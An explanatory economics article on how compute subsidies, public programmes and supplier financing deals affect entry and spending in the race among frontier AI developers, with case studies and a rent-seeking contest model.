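# Compute subsidies and the race among frontier AI developers

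## What are compute subsidies, and what does it mean for AI developers to race?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, supplied by chips, data centres and electricity. The industry measures it by the number of calculations performed or in chip-hours. A compute subsidy is any arrangement that provides compute below its market price, whoever pays the difference. Governments grant such subsidies to universities and companies, cloud companies give away credits, and some AI laboratories publish models that took a great deal of compute to train.

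Many of these programmes have modest aims, such as keeping universities in a field whose equipment they can no longer afford. The worry is about frontier developers, the small group of companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies compete partly to be first. Cheaper compute might bring more of them into that competition, or lead each of them to spend more on it than the winner could ever earn back. Most of the work on this possibility is theoretical and borrows many terms from economics.

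### What developers do with their compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides a frontier developer's compute into three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm. Serving customers means running finished models, which the industry calls inference, to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. All three uses need the same kind of chip, and each chip-hour can go to only one of them, so a developer that wants to give safety research another percentage point of its compute has to take it from customers or capability research.

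Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually detailed view of this in the October 2026 prospectus for its first public sale of shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. At least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. These proportions shift quickly from year to year. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025.

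Safety research gets much less compute. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reported that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, and so an even smaller share of the company's total compute. The company called the figure conservative because it counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. The part of safety research that also makes models more capable is called capability spillover. The figure is thin evidence, since it comes from one week of best-effort labelling at one company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how laboratories allocate compute, but for now theorists mostly assume their numbers, including Gan, who starts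 with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers.

Since the uses share one pool, a subsidy meant for one can end up supporting another. If a government gave a developer free chip-hours for safety research, the developer could move its existing safety chips to capability work, and the total effort on safety might hardly change. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the opposite shift, moving chips out of capability research to slow the frontier. In their illustration, capability research's share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, while customers receive 51 percent. But the chips are not perfectly interchangeable. Anthropic warned investors that it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure that is poorly suited to its later needs.

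Extra compute also speeds up research less than proportionally. In Gan's main scenario, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so doubling the compute makes research about 41 percent faster. Halving research's share of compute lengthens an 18-month programme by only 4.1 months, partly because the total stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes the square-root relationship, and his conclusions change when he varies it, but some diminishing return of this kind limits how much cheaper chips speed up the race.

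### Four ways in which subsidies differ

A public body, a company or an AI developer can pay for a compute subsidy. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a programme in Shenzhen under which the city covers up to half of firms' compute costs. Microsoft and Nvidia donate cloud credits to American researchers through a government pilot scheme, one of several that *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) surveys. A developer can also subsidise its own users, as happens when someone uses Claude for free.

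Investment by a cloud company is harder to classify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and also sell it compute. However circular these payments look, they subsidise Anthropic only to the extent that it pays less than the market price for compute or the investors pay more than a fair price for their shares.

Who receives the subsidy matters just as much. A university group studying proteins will not use its credits to train a frontier model, and a start-up with a few hundred chips probably won't either. But the same discount could allow a company just behind the leaders to compete with them. Safety researchers are a special case, since their results may help every developer.

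Subsidies also differ in which cost they lower. Suppose a developer pays a fixed cost F to start competing, then buys q chip-hours at a price p each, for a total of F + pq. A use subsidy lowers the price of each additional chip-hour. If it covers a fraction x of the price, the total becomes F + (1 − x)pq, and the developer has a reason to buy more chip-hours than before. An entry subsidy covers part of the fixed cost, however much compute the recipient later uses. If it is worth g, the total becomes (F − g) + pq. The price of the next chip-hour stays the same, but the subsidy may bring in a company that would otherwise have stayed out.

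The Shenzhen programme is a use subsidy, at least until its annual budget runs out. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and adapt, works more like an entry subsidy, since a newcomer who builds on it can skip much of the original training. A block of free credits can be either. It is a use subsidy for a small group that never uses up its block, because each additional chip-hour is free. For a large developer that uses up the block in a week and keeps buying, it is in effect a lump sum.

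Finally, subsidies carry different conditions. The European Union's shared supercomputers are free to use, but companies must commit to publishing their results, as Nagar and Eaves explain. In China, researchers pay to use the public computing network, so they receive a subsidy only if the fee is below the market price. A government could also require safety tests or exclude the training of models above a certain size, and such conditions might influence a subsidy's effect on the race more than the amount of money involved.

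### Why people call compute scarce

When people call compute scarce, they usually mean that buyers want more of it at today's prices than suppliers can deliver soon. This is a stronger claim than the loose sense in which everything with a price is scarce. Anthropic told investors that it has consistently had more customer demand than it has compute to serve.

Supply responds slowly for physical reasons. Typically one company, such as Nvidia, designs the chips, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them, and a third company houses them in a data centre that needs a connection to the power grid. A delay at any stage holds up the rest. Power is enough of a concern that on 18 June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according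 to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The order is a sign of strain over grid access and who pays for it, but it does not measure how long a new data centre has to wait.

Large buyers respond by reserving capacity well ahead. Anthropic linked its 2026 results to compute it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier, and Tom's Hardware found that its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total for all its compute deals between $542 billion and $567 billion. Tom's Hardware added up the individual deals and got $782 billion to $807 billion, but that sum mixes guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates. Anthropic left its own total blank. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential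 draft that put planned spending at $518 billion or more, reported that Anthropic would owe about 80 percent of it whether or not it used the compute.

When one buyer reserves computing capacity, others cannot use it. A developer that needs more can rent it at short notice, but Anthropic noted that this usually costs more per unit. Anthropic also warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and build their own AI products, might put their own needs first.

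One reason to discount this evidence a little is that most of it comes from a single company's prospectus, and companies list every risk they can think of in such documents. Demand also exceeds supply only at the prices Anthropic has chosen to charge, and Gan reads the same filing as a sign that the company sells less inference than customers would buy, to keep chips for research. The leading laboratories have not bought up the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, though it adds that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be expanding faster than the industry as a whole. The scarcity is therefore mainly a matter of timing. A developer that wants a very large block of the best chips this year will struggle to get it.

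The effect of a compute subsidy depends heavily on the time frame. While the stock of chips is fixed, subsidizing one user's compute mostly makes compute scarcer or more expensive for others. Over several years, the extra demand can fund new factories and power plants, which increase the total supply of compute.

### Races, rents and shared hazards

A race is a competition in which the reward depends on finishing ahead of rivals, so each competitor gains by speeding up. Two dentists in the same town compete, but neither gains much by finishing a filling before the other. Frontier AI developers seem to be somewhere between the dentists and a pure race. Several of them earn large revenues at the same time, so coming second is clearly worth something, but they behave as though their rank matters a great deal. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the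 company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that can improve AI.

Racers compete for a rent, which is the return to a winner or an owner beyond what was needed to induce the effort. Rent dissipation occurs when competitors use up that rent by spending to get it, and over-dissipation occurs when they spend more than the rent is worth.

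Suppose a town will give one baker the only permit for a stall at the railway station. The permit carries an economic rent of $10,000, meaning the winner earns that much more than she could elsewhere. Five equally good bakers apply, so each has a one-in-five chance, worth $2,000 on average. If each spends $2,000 on drawings and free samples, together they spend $10,000, which uses up the whole rent. If they are too optimistic, they will spend even more. A baker who believes she has an even chance may be willing to spend up to $5,000, and if all five believe this, they could spend $25,000 on a $10,000 permit.

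Suppose instead that the bakers judge their chances correctly, and the town offers to refund half of what they spend on their applications. Each can now order $4,000 worth of drawings for $2,000 of her own money. The total comes to $20,000, twice what the permit is worth, and the town pays the excess. Subsidised rivals can therefore over-dissipate a rent without misjudging their chances, so it matters whether a study counts total spending or only the competitors' own money.

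The comparison is a little unfair to AI companies. The bakers' drawings are thrown away, whereas an AI developer's spending produces models that people use, and some of the value goes to customers and is not part of the developer's rent. Economists who study subsidies sometimes count only the benefit to customers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* judges a compute subsidy by the gain to consumers minus the public money spent, and finds that the gain can exceed the spending when costs are low enough. Spending can also use up a rent where there is no prize, as with a common-pool resource, where it is hard to exclude users and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Under open access, with no rule on who may fish or how much, fishermen keep adding boats until the profit is gone.

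Nobody can yet say how AI spending compares with the rents at stake, because the rents lie in the future. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver in full, while its revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that the company's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. It may get there, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier. Fast-growing companies typically spend ahead of income, and this would amount to over-dissipation only if the rivals' combined spending turned out to exceed their combined rents.

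The AI race involves a shared hazard, which makes it more worrying than the bakers' contest. A shared hazard is the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every developer, whichever of them caused it. People who live in a row of wooden houses face one, since a fire that a careless neighbour starts will also burn the careful neighbour's house. Gan has in mind a permanent loss of human control over AI. He divides this risk into a part that builds up with every month a capable model is in use and a part that comes with each gain in capability, however slowly developers make it. Going slower therefore lengthens the exposure to dangerous models but gives safety research more time, and in his account the net effect depends on how productive that research is.

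Safety also has a cost for the developer that provides it, called the safety tax. The safety-performance trade-off is the degree to which higher capability makes a given level of safety more expensive. A developer in a race may be tempted to skimp on safety, since it bears the whole cost of its own caution while its rivals share the benefit.

### Three questions about any subsidy

With these terms, the dispute over compute subsidies can be divided into three questions. Does the subsidy bring in rivals who would otherwise have stayed out? Does it raise the rivals' total spending above the rents at stake? Does it change how careful the developers are?

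A subsidy can affect the number of rivals and their total spending differently. A discount on every chip-hour, offered only to the companies already at the frontier, would add no rivals but might raise spending a good deal. A grant that covers a newcomer's starting costs could add a rival without lowering the established companies' compute costs. Total spending would then depend on how those companies reacted, since some might spend more to compete and others might cut back.

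Care is the least predictable of the three. Jensen and colleagues model competing developers in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) and find that cheaper compute can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as compute grows. They also find that subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival can often do harm. A subsidy could therefore increase spending on the race and still make it safer, or reduce spending and make it more dangerous.

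## How far do today's subsidies lower the cost of entering the frontier?

A subsidy can bring in a new frontier developer only if it covers a fair part of the cost of competing at the frontier, and Anthropic's accounts give the best public measure of that cost. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $18.81 billion, or about $69 million a day, according to Periodista Digital's *Anthropic se prepara para salir a bolsa tras crecer un 1200 %* (2026). That is a rate of about $25 billion a year. More than half of the nine-month total, nearly $9.9 billion, came in the third quarter, when spending averaged $107 million a day.

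A newcomer would not have to match all of this spending, because it would have no customers to serve at first. If research and training take about two thirds of the total, as they did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the comparable cost is closer to $17 billion a year. A newcomer could also stay behind the leaders and copy what works.

Training a single model costs much less than running a frontier laboratory. The technical report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in December 2024 put the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and failed experiments. Estimates for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, start at about $100 million. A $50 million subsidy could therefore pay for a respectable model, but it would cover very little of what a company must spend to stay at the frontier year after year.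 Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. An entrant would need backers who could bear losses of that kind.

### What the main programmes offer

The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. The federal share, announced in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), includes research awards as well as compute. In October 2026 eleven companies pledged a further $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing. Nvidia pledged $1 billion of this and the chipmaker AMD $500 million, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. In July the U.S. Department of Energy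 (2026) had announced more than $800 million from partners, some of it in expertise and direct funding. The two totals may overlap, so adding them could double-count some contributions.

National Compute is a new company that pools computing capacity from several cloud providers. It plans to give the Genesis Mission $100 million in credits, according to a Politico report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. MeriTalk's list of donors doesn't include National Compute, but it does include a $100 million pledge from a company called AMP. These could be the same gift reported under different names, but that is a guess.

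The headline sums also don't show how much anyone will receive. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* pointed out that the White House fact sheet gave no delivery period for the $2.4 billion, no division among agencies and no valuation method. The valuation method matters. Suppose a cloud company lists a chip-hour at $4 and pays $2 to provide it. A million donated hours count as $4 million in a press release, but they cost the company $2 million if the chips would otherwise have stood idle, and the full $4 million if it had to turn away a paying customer. Paying customers are plentiful now, and The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* called it unclear how the donors will set capacity aside for science.

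AI companies give credits to start-ups for commercial reasons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power*, OpenAI and Anthropic have been outbidding each other for the companies in Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains young start-ups. Anthropic raised its offer from $30,000 to $500,000, and OpenAI matched it. OpenAI also courts scientists with free access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*. Several Chinese cities subsidise compute too. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* describes Beijing's scheme for firms that offer large AI models and gives its budget.

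The table gives the sums that sponsors have announced, with the year where a figure dates from before 2026.

| Programme | Who pays | Who receives | Announced size | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | National Science Foundation, other agencies, companies | American researchers and teachers | First donations included $30m from Nvidia and $20m from Microsoft (2024) | Researchers apply project by project |
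| Genesis Mission (US) | Federal agencies and 11 companies | Federal agencies and their research partners | More than $5bn federal, only partly compute; $2.4bn in company pledges | Work on national science challenges |
| CalCompute | State of California | Researchers working in the public interest | No budget in the law that created it (2025) | Starts only if the legislature funds it; plan due by January 2027 |
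| AI Research Resource (UK) | UK government | Researchers and smaller firms | £225m for the Isambard-AI machine (2023); aim of 20 times the capacity by 2030 | Applicants compete for time |
| AI factories (EU) | EU and member states | Researchers, start-ups, smaller firms | €10bn for 2021–27, including supercomputers | Free use, but companies must publish results |
| AI gigafactories (EU, planned) | EU, member states, private investors | Developers of large models | €20bn fund for up to five sites, about 100,000 chips each (2025) | Private partners must invest too |
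| IndiaAI Mission | Government of India | Start-ups, researchers, public bodies | About $1.25bn over five years, only partly compute (2024) | Covers up to 40% of compute costs |
| Beijing scheme | City government | Firms offering large AI models | 100m yuan a year | Pays for computing power only |
| Shenzhen scheme | City government | Firms and research bodies | Up to 500m yuan a year (2024) | Covers up to half of compute costs |
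| Start-up credits | OpenAI, Anthropic, cloud companies | Start-ups, above all from Y Combinator | $500,000 each from OpenAI and Anthropic; up to $500,000 from Google Cloud | OpenAI offers another $1.5m in return for shares |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | OpenAI | 10,000 scientists at first, 100,000 through 2027 | Part of a commitment of more than $250m through 2027 | Selected institutions; use of finished models |
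| TPU Research Cloud | Google | Researchers | Free time on Google's own AI chips; no published sum | Google expects users to publish |

Very little of this is open to a company that wants to train a frontier model. OpenAI's offers to start-ups and scientists give access to models it has already trained, which helps people build on OpenAI's models but not compete with them. The research programmes divide their machines among many projects. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reported that the first 278 team awards of the Genesis Mission included more companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profits. But the $293 million funding call is split among hundreds of teams, an average of about $1 million each, including any money for compute.

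### The programmes against a frontier developer's bill

Beijing's 100 million yuan is about $14 million at seven yuan to the dollar. At its average rate of spending in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic would have spent that much in five hours. The subsidy is 0.06 percent of the $25 billion annual bill, and the city divides it among many firms.

National Compute's $100 million is 0.4 percent of the same bill, or a day and a half of spending. At the third quarter's pace, it would cover less than a day.

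Of the sums here, only the companies' pledges to the Genesis Mission look large beside a frontier budget. If the donors delivered all $2.4 billion in one year, it would equal 9.6 percent of Anthropic's annual bill, or five weeks of its spending. Amazon pledged its part as credits over three years. If the other donors kept to the same schedule, the pledges would equal 3.2 percent of that bill each year, split among more than 15 agencies.

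These ratios overstate how much of the cost public programmes cover, because the cost keeps growing. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑*, reported that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's infrastructure commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. But a subsidy can change a decision without covering the whole cost. A few million dollars of free compute could produce a first model that persuades an investor who is already close to backing a new laboratory. Small grants can therefore help a company get started, though they cannot keep it at the frontier.

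### Who keeps the benefit

The recipient of a subsidy does not always keep it. When a government helps tenants with their rent and flats are scarce, for example, some of the money goes to landlords through higher rents. With AI subsidies, the company that owns the model is often the one that benefits in this way.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* analyzes a market with one model owner and two firms that build competing products, such as legal assistants, on its model. Each firm cleans its own data, pays the owner to fine-tune the model on that data (train it further for the firm's purpose), and pays again whenever customers use the fine-tuned model. The owner pays for the chips. A subsidy towards the cost of the chips lowers the price of fine-tuning, so the firms buy more of it and consumers get better products.

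The subsidy is worth the public money only when compute and data cleaning are both cheap, probably because fine-tuning needs both. If a set of medical records is very expensive to clean, cheaper chips will not lead a firm to clean many more of them. Since chips get cheaper over time, a subsidy that wastes money now may pay for itself later. In the model, measures that increase price competition between the two firms work when costs are high, which is exactly when subsidies fail.

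The frontier developer and the application firms can both profit from the subsidy, and consumers are better off too, which makes it attractive to a government that wants everyone's consent. In the race, help for application firms can therefore enrich the frontier developer that supplies them. The economic model includes only one such developer, so it cannot show whether a subsidy would bring in a rival.

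*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses competition between an established developer and a new one over two periods. In the first period, the established developer sets a licence fee and decides how much to publish about its model. A deployer, a firm that adapts the model for users, learns from experience and can adapt the same model more cheaply later. In the second period, the new developer offers a competing model, and the deployer chooses whether to switch. The information the established developer has published makes switching easier.

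Suppose a deployer pays $10 for each use of a model, and the government introduces a $2 subsidy. The deployer would pay $8 if the fee stayed the same, but the established developer may raise its fee to $13, leaving the deployer to pay $11. These numbers are only an illustration, but Xu and colleagues prove that the fee can rise by more than the subsidy. This happens when learning is strong enough that, without the subsidy, the developer would keep its fee low so that the deployer builds up experience and stays. The subsidy supports usage even at a high fee, so a low fee is no longer worth the lost revenue. The developer charges more and keeps its customer by publishing less, which makes the rival's model harder to adopt. Adaptation falls, and society is worse off even without counting what the subsidy costs the treasury.

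With weaker learning, the same small subsidy can benefit both developers, the deployer and consumers. The established developer stops trying to keep the deployer, publishes everything and charges a high fee until the deployer moves to the newcomer. A subsidy to users can therefore help a new developer or shut it out, depending on how much of a customer's experience is useful only with one model.

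Xu and colleagues cite the European AI factories as an example of public support, but they model a payment per use, which those factories do not make. Nobody has measured how much of an actual compute subsidy model owners absorb. Xu and colleagues' argument fits start-up credits fairly well. Singh, in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are funding startups with AI credits*, explains that a start-up that has built a product on one company's model must change and retest it before moving to another, and that the companies offering credits count on this. When OpenAI gives credits for its own model, it controls both the fee and the discount, and it expects to earn the money back from customers who stay. For now, the start-ups seem to be benefiting. Some have used one company's offer to bargain with another, and others have delayed raising money because their costs fell so much.

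### Compute in return for shares and purchases

Private arrangements between laboratories and their suppliers are many times larger than any public programme. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of it on their cloud services, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reported that by the time of Anthropic's prospectus, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and that they had promised up to $15 billion and $20 billion more, respectively, if Anthropic met certain terms.

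A formula shows how large the subsidy in such a deal is. Let the investor pay I for shares with a fair value of V at the time, and let the laboratory agree to buy q chip-hours at a price p when the market price is m. The subsidy is then

(I − V) + (m − p)q.

The subsidy is the overpayment for the laboratory's shares plus the discount on compute. It can be negative if the laboratory has to buy compute at a price that later turns out to be too high.

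No public document contains enough information to apply this formula to Anthropic. The available evidence suggests that the investors were not giving money away. Amazon held $6.2 billion of notes that it could convert into Anthropic shares, and at the end of June 2026 they were worth about $108.6 billion, according to a broker quoted in Periodista Digital. But we cannot infer from that later value what a fair price would have been in 2023, when the company might well have failed.

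But a compute deal can help an entrant even when it includes no subsidy. A young company with a good team and no cash cannot order a billion dollars' worth of chips. A supplier that accepts shares as payment removes this obstacle, even if it charges the full market price. Economists call this relaxing a financing constraint, and it may well do more than a lower price to bring in new rivals.

Lenders and guarantors do the same for a company without a long credit history. Google has guaranteed a data centre in Louisiana for Anthropic, as The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* reported. In other deals, a separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. One such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another of $63 billion in October 2026. If Broadcom's guarantee lowered the interest rate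 on the larger loan by one percentage point, it would save $630 million a year, over six times National Compute's gift. That saving would be a subsidy only if Broadcom charged less for the guarantee than a bank would, which it has its own reason to do because the money buys chips.

Some arrangements reward each further purchase. In October 2025 AMD granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages, as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. The shares effectively subsidize OpenAI's use of the chips. Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic also becomes available in step with Amazon's delivery of compute, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors.

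In exchange, the laboratories take on heavy obligations. Anthropic's updated prospectus puts its commitments for computing and chips at $895.4 billion through 2045, and the company largely cannot back out of them. These commitments include $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $120.5 billion to SpaceX. Such contracts make compute a fixed cost rather than one that rises and falls with the business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a laboratory that overestimates its growth by a year could go bankrupt.

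These deals also make entry harder for the next company. Antena 3 reported that cloud companies often prefer long contracts with the biggest laboratories and that smaller ones struggle to get capacity. Erik Bernhardsson, whose company Modal sells computing power, complained to the Indian Express that "Anthropic is gobbling up a lot of the capacity". So financing that let one newcomer in may raise the cost of entry for the next, at least until suppliers build more capacity.

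Competition authorities have examined the partnerships and mostly chosen not to intervene. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed four under its merger rules. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because, although Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI, it had not gained control. The authority was ruling on its jurisdiction and did not find that the partnerships were good for competition.

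In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud, and that the investors received shares, some rights to revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The staff worried that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, and more expensive for a laboratory to change cloud providers. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges possible conflicts of interest with its cloud suppliers, which also resell its models.

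### Five companies and institutes that tried

Anthropic is the clearest case of an entrant that reached the frontier with its suppliers' help. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and Jin called it the industry leader in November 2026. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* that it had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. A company that young probably could not have rented so much without Amazon and Google. But Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, six months before Amazon announced its investment, and had by then raised hundreds of millions of dollars from other investors. Supplier finance seems to have mattered more for keeping the company at the frontier than for getting it started, and public subsidies played no visible part.

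Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, had some public help. When it published its first model that autumn, it thanked both a commercial cloud provider and the operators of Leonardo, a European public supercomputer in Italy, for resources. It had also raised €105 million from private investors within weeks of its founding. Public compute may have saved it some money and time when it was short of both. Mistral has since become a sizeable business with a reputation for efficient models, many of them open-weight, but it has not overtaken the American leaders. Its case shows that subsidised compute can help a company enter the AI industry, which is much easier than helping it reach the frontier.

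DeepSeek came closer to the frontier with less outside help. High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the laboratory. The fund had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which in the company's own tests roughly matched an OpenAI model from a few months earlier on mathematics and programming. High-Flyer's support could be called a subsidy, because DeepSeek's researchers did not have to pay a market price for their chips, but it came from a rich owner who wanted the research done. This could happen again without any change in government spending.

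The Indian start-up Sarvam is a better test of public money. In April 2025 the IndiaAI Mission chose it to build a national language model and gave it subsidised use of 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips for six months. Running them continuously would have given Sarvam almost 18 million chip-hours, more than six times the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final run on similar chips. The comparison overstates Sarvam's advantage in compute, because its allocation also had to cover experiments and mistakes, which DeepSeek's figure excludes. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters and a strong emphasis on Indian languages. They were a real achievement for a small company, but they were not at the frontier.

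Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025, permits a cleaner comparison. The public paid for its compute almost entirely. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations in a training run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and read 15 trillion tokens:

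6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

DeepSeek's V3 was trained on about as much text, 14.8 trillion tokens, but uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Apertus used nearly twice as much computation in its main training run but was clearly weaker on most tests. The Swiss team wanted a model that anyone could inspect, with open training data that respected the wishes of website owners, and these choices reduced its performance somewhat. DeepSeek also had a more efficient design and put considerable work into later training.

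The Indian and Swiss projects suggest that entrants lack more than compute. Methods, data and experienced people make up a large part of the fixed cost of entry, and none of the programmes in the table provides much of these. Five cases cannot prove this, particularly as they include no company that failed for lack of compute before anyone heard of it. Such failures would be the best evidence for subsidies, but few are recorded.

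### Should governments want more frontier companies?

Anjney Midha, a co-founder of National Compute, told Politico that there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and that cheaper access to compute would lower the barriers to entry. He argues that a few large laboratories should not decide alone what researchers can try. National Compute's network is meant to let a small user pay only for the capacity it uses, or reserve a larger block for a big project. The company sells access to that network, so it would profit if governments agreed with him.

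The capacity he describes is too small for frontier development. National Compute hopes to pool 2 gigawatts by 2030. Split among a thousand companies, that is 2 megawatts each, and Anthropic had 700 times as much in 2025. Thousands more companies could easily train useful models of moderate size, but thousands "like Anthropic" would need more electricity than the United States uses. Pooled capacity also isn't a subsidy if its users pay the market rate, though it may help them get chips they couldn't otherwise find.

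The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has advised against spending public funds on an industry that is already so lucrative. The advice is persuasive when applied to the leading developers, because public money changes little when private investors are ready to pay for the same thing. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss*. Another $100 million from a government would mostly benefit Anthropic's shareholders.

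The advice is less persuasive for projects that investors have no reason to fund. Few investors would have paid for Apertus, whose makers gave away the model and its training recipe. A newcomer that gets its compute from Amazon or Google also gains a powerful shareholder that sells rival models. Some governments would pay to have a developer without such ties, or may simply want one in their own country. These reasons to subsidise particular kinds of developer hold even if the world already has enough frontier companies, but they do not show that adding another would be safe.

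The European gigafactories are the programme most likely to show how far subsidies can lower the cost of entry. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, a site with 100,000 chips would draw about 150 megawatts, roughly a ninth of what Anthropic had in 2025. A developer with the whole site to itself could run a serious research programme, but it would still be far smaller than the leaders, since Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If several dozen companies share the site, as they share Europe's existing supercomputers, each will get about as much as Sarvam did.

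## When do subsidised rivals spend more than the prize is worth?

Economists often analyse spending races with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980 to explain why companies lobby for government favours. The model works like a raffle. Each rival buys tickets, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the tickets sold. In the AI race, the tickets would be units of compute, and the prize would be the rent that goes to the leading developer. The same algebra applies if developers instead split the rent in proportion to their compute.

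### The contest without a subsidy

Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and a unit of compute costs 1. If one rival buys x units and all the rivals together buy X, its expected profit before the cost of entry is

Vx/X − x.

The rival should keep buying until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the expected winnings. An extra unit raises the chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so the rival stops when

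V(X − x)/X² = 1.

Equal rivals buy equal amounts of compute, so X = nx. Substituting this into the equation gives compute of V(n − 1)/n² per rival and V(n − 1)/n in total. Each rival wins V/n on average, so its average profit after paying for compute is V/n².

Each rival must cover F, the fixed cost of entering, out of that profit. Newcomers have a reason to enter as long as V/n² is greater than F, so the number of rivals settles at n = √(V/F).

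Suppose the prize is 100 and entry costs 4. Five rivals enter, and each spends another 16 on compute and expects to win 20. Together they spend 80 on compute and 20 on entry, which uses up the whole prize. If newcomers keep entering until no profit is left, the rivals' own spending has to equal the prize.

*The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent Seeking Contests* recounts two views, both established by the end of the 1970s, of how much rivals would spend. Richard Posner held that total spending equals the prize, which relies on free entry. Tullock held that it can exceed the prize when small differences in effort matter a great deal. He raised each rival's effort to a power R before working out the shares. With n rivals, spending exceeds the prize when R is greater than n/(n − 1), or 1.25 with five rivals. (In the example above, R is 1.) But every rival would then expect to lose money,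 and could stay out instead. So rivals who judge their chances correctly and spend only their own money should not, on average, spend more in total than the prize is worth.

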